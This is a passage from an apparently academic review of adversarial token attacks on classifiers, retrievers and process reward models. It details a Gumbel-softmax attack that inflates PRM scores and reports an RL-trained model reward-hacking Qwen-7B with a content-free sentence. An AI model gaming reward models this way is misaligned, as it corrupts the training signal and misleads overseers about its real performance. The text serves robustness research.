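Here $q$ is a problem, $\tau$ a flawed solution, $B$ the set of such pairs, and $R$ the reward after adding $k$ mixed embeddings $e$. $\Omega$ is the entropy of the token probabilities $p$, which is zero when each position has all its probability on a single token. In the earlier example with three possible tokens, the entropy is 0.83 at a temperature of 1 and 0.44 at 0.5, where the mixture is sharper.

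The search starts with $\lambda = 0.0001$, so that it can explore mixtures freely, and raises it to 0.1. With 100 tokens and an average entropy of 0.1 per position, the final penalty is $0.1 \times 100 \times 0.1 = 1$, which would cancel the largest possible gain in reward, from 0 to 1. Unlike GBDA, this attack penalizes mixtures more and more heavily until only real tokens score well.

Tiwari and colleagues optimised one set of tokens on eight flawed solutions from AIME 2024 and tried it on eight from AIME 2025. The average rewards were:

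| Reward model | Problems | No tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 2024 (optimised) | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork-1.5B | 2025 (new) | 0.305 | 0.335 | 0.529 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 2024 (optimised) | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Skywork-7B | 2025 (new) | 0.320 | 0.261 | 0.389 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 2024 (optimised) | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |
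| Qwen-7B | 2025 (new) | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.282 | 0.245 |

On Skywork-1.5B, adding 100 optimised tokens quadrupled the reward, and the same tokens worked almost as well on new problems. They were mostly connecting words such as "therefore" and formatting marks, so the model seems to reward text that looks like a proof. (The paper's graph of this search starts at 0.11 instead of 0.237, probably because the search begins with 100 unoptimised tokens attached.) Skywork-7B gained at most 0.07, and Qwen-7B's reward fell on the 2024 problems. The introduction's claim that 100 tokens push rewards above 0.9 therefore holds for only one of the three models.

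### Whether taking the lowest score protects Qwen-7B

Tiwari and colleagues attribute Qwen-7B's resistance to the way they combine its scores. For the Skywork models, $R$ is the score of the last step. For Qwen-7B, which learned to find the first error, it is the lowest score of any step:

$$R_{\text{Skywork}} = r_n, \qquad R_{\text{Qwen}} = \min_i r_i .$$

They argue that raising one step's score lowers others. Taking the minimum does make the search harder, since the gradient at any moment comes only from the lowest-scoring step. But the formula allows all the scores to rise together, and the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

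Skywork-7B also resisted, although its reward depends only on the last step, so resistance must have another possible cause. The tokens also followed the solution for Skywork. For Qwen-7B they came between the problem and the solution, because tokens after the first error could not affect that step's score. Using the minimum step score for Skywork, or the last step's score for Qwen, would separate these effects.

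The search may also have failed. One optimised token lowered Qwen-7B's reward from 0.658 to 0.355, and Skywork-7B's from 0.287 to 0.222. Perhaps any token in that position lowers the reward, but with only one token to choose, the researchers could have checked this by trying the entire vocabulary. Without that check, the results are weak evidence that the 7B models are robust. Carlini's tests on problems with known solutions showed that failed attacks were weak evidence of robustness for chat models too. Each set also had only eight solutions, and the researchers used one random seed. Qwen-7B's reward without any tokens was 0.658 on one set and 0.287 on the other, a larger difference than most of the changes in the table.

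Reinforcement learning exposed weaknesses that the token search did not. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model to maximise Qwen-7B's reward. Within 100 training steps, the model's reward reached 1.0, but its accuracy was 0%. It had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." A solution with no mathematical claims contains no wrong step, so even its lowest score is high. The token attack had to leave the flawed solution in place, so this result doesn't refute the explanation for that attack, but it does show that taking the minimum doesn't make the reward hard to exploit.

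With Skywork-1.5B as the reward model, the trained model's score rose above 0.8 while its accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. On new problems, its solutions had an average score of 0.641, compared with 0.246 before training. Rephrasing the solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording alone.

### Comparing the three targets

All three attacks use gradients to choose tokens that move a label or score in the wrong direction. They differ in almost everything else that affects a success rate:

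| | Classifier | Retriever | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output attacked | Probability of a label | Similarity of two vectors | Score for a solution |
| Loss | Cross-entropy for the wrong label | Negative average similarity to many queries | Negative average reward, plus entropy penalty |
| Optimiser | GCG | HotFlip with checked candidates | Gumbel-softmax mixtures |
| What the attacker adds | Ten tokens to each text | New passages to a collection | Up to 100 tokens, shared by all solutions |
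| Measure | Share of texts with a changed label | Share of new queries with an added passage in the top 20 | Average reward |

A 90% success rate on spam and the same rate on search queries do not indicate equal weakness. A spam classifier has only one wrong label, while an added passage has to outrank nearly all of several million others. But the retrieval attacker can add 50 passages and needs only one to succeed. The reward results are averages, not success rates. An average reward of 0.95 shows that the score is badly wrong, but not how many flawed solutions would now score higher than correct ones.

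Within each experiment, where comparisons are more reliable, the larger model was often harder to attack. This was true of Pythia on IMDB, the Qwen3 retrievers and the two Skywork models, but not of Pythia or Qwen2.5 on Spam.

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, propose a common test for retrievers, reward models and rerankers, which read a query and a passage together. The attacker edits an irrelevant passage or a rejected response, and succeeds if the passage ranks first or the response scores higher than the one people preferred. This would turn the reward results into success rates, although ranking first among many passages is still harder than beating one response. The test also assumes that the edits don't make the bad text better, which is safe to assume for gibberish but less so when a masked language model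 proposes fluent replacements.

Tamber and colleagues' searches test 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps, because smaller budgets made models look more robust than they were. Howe's two-step attacks on Helpful and Harmless tested 256 candidates in total. Tamber and colleagues also found that training against one kind of attack often fails to protect against others, and that combining several kinds protects better. Reward models trained this way were harder for a language model to exploit during reinforcement learning.
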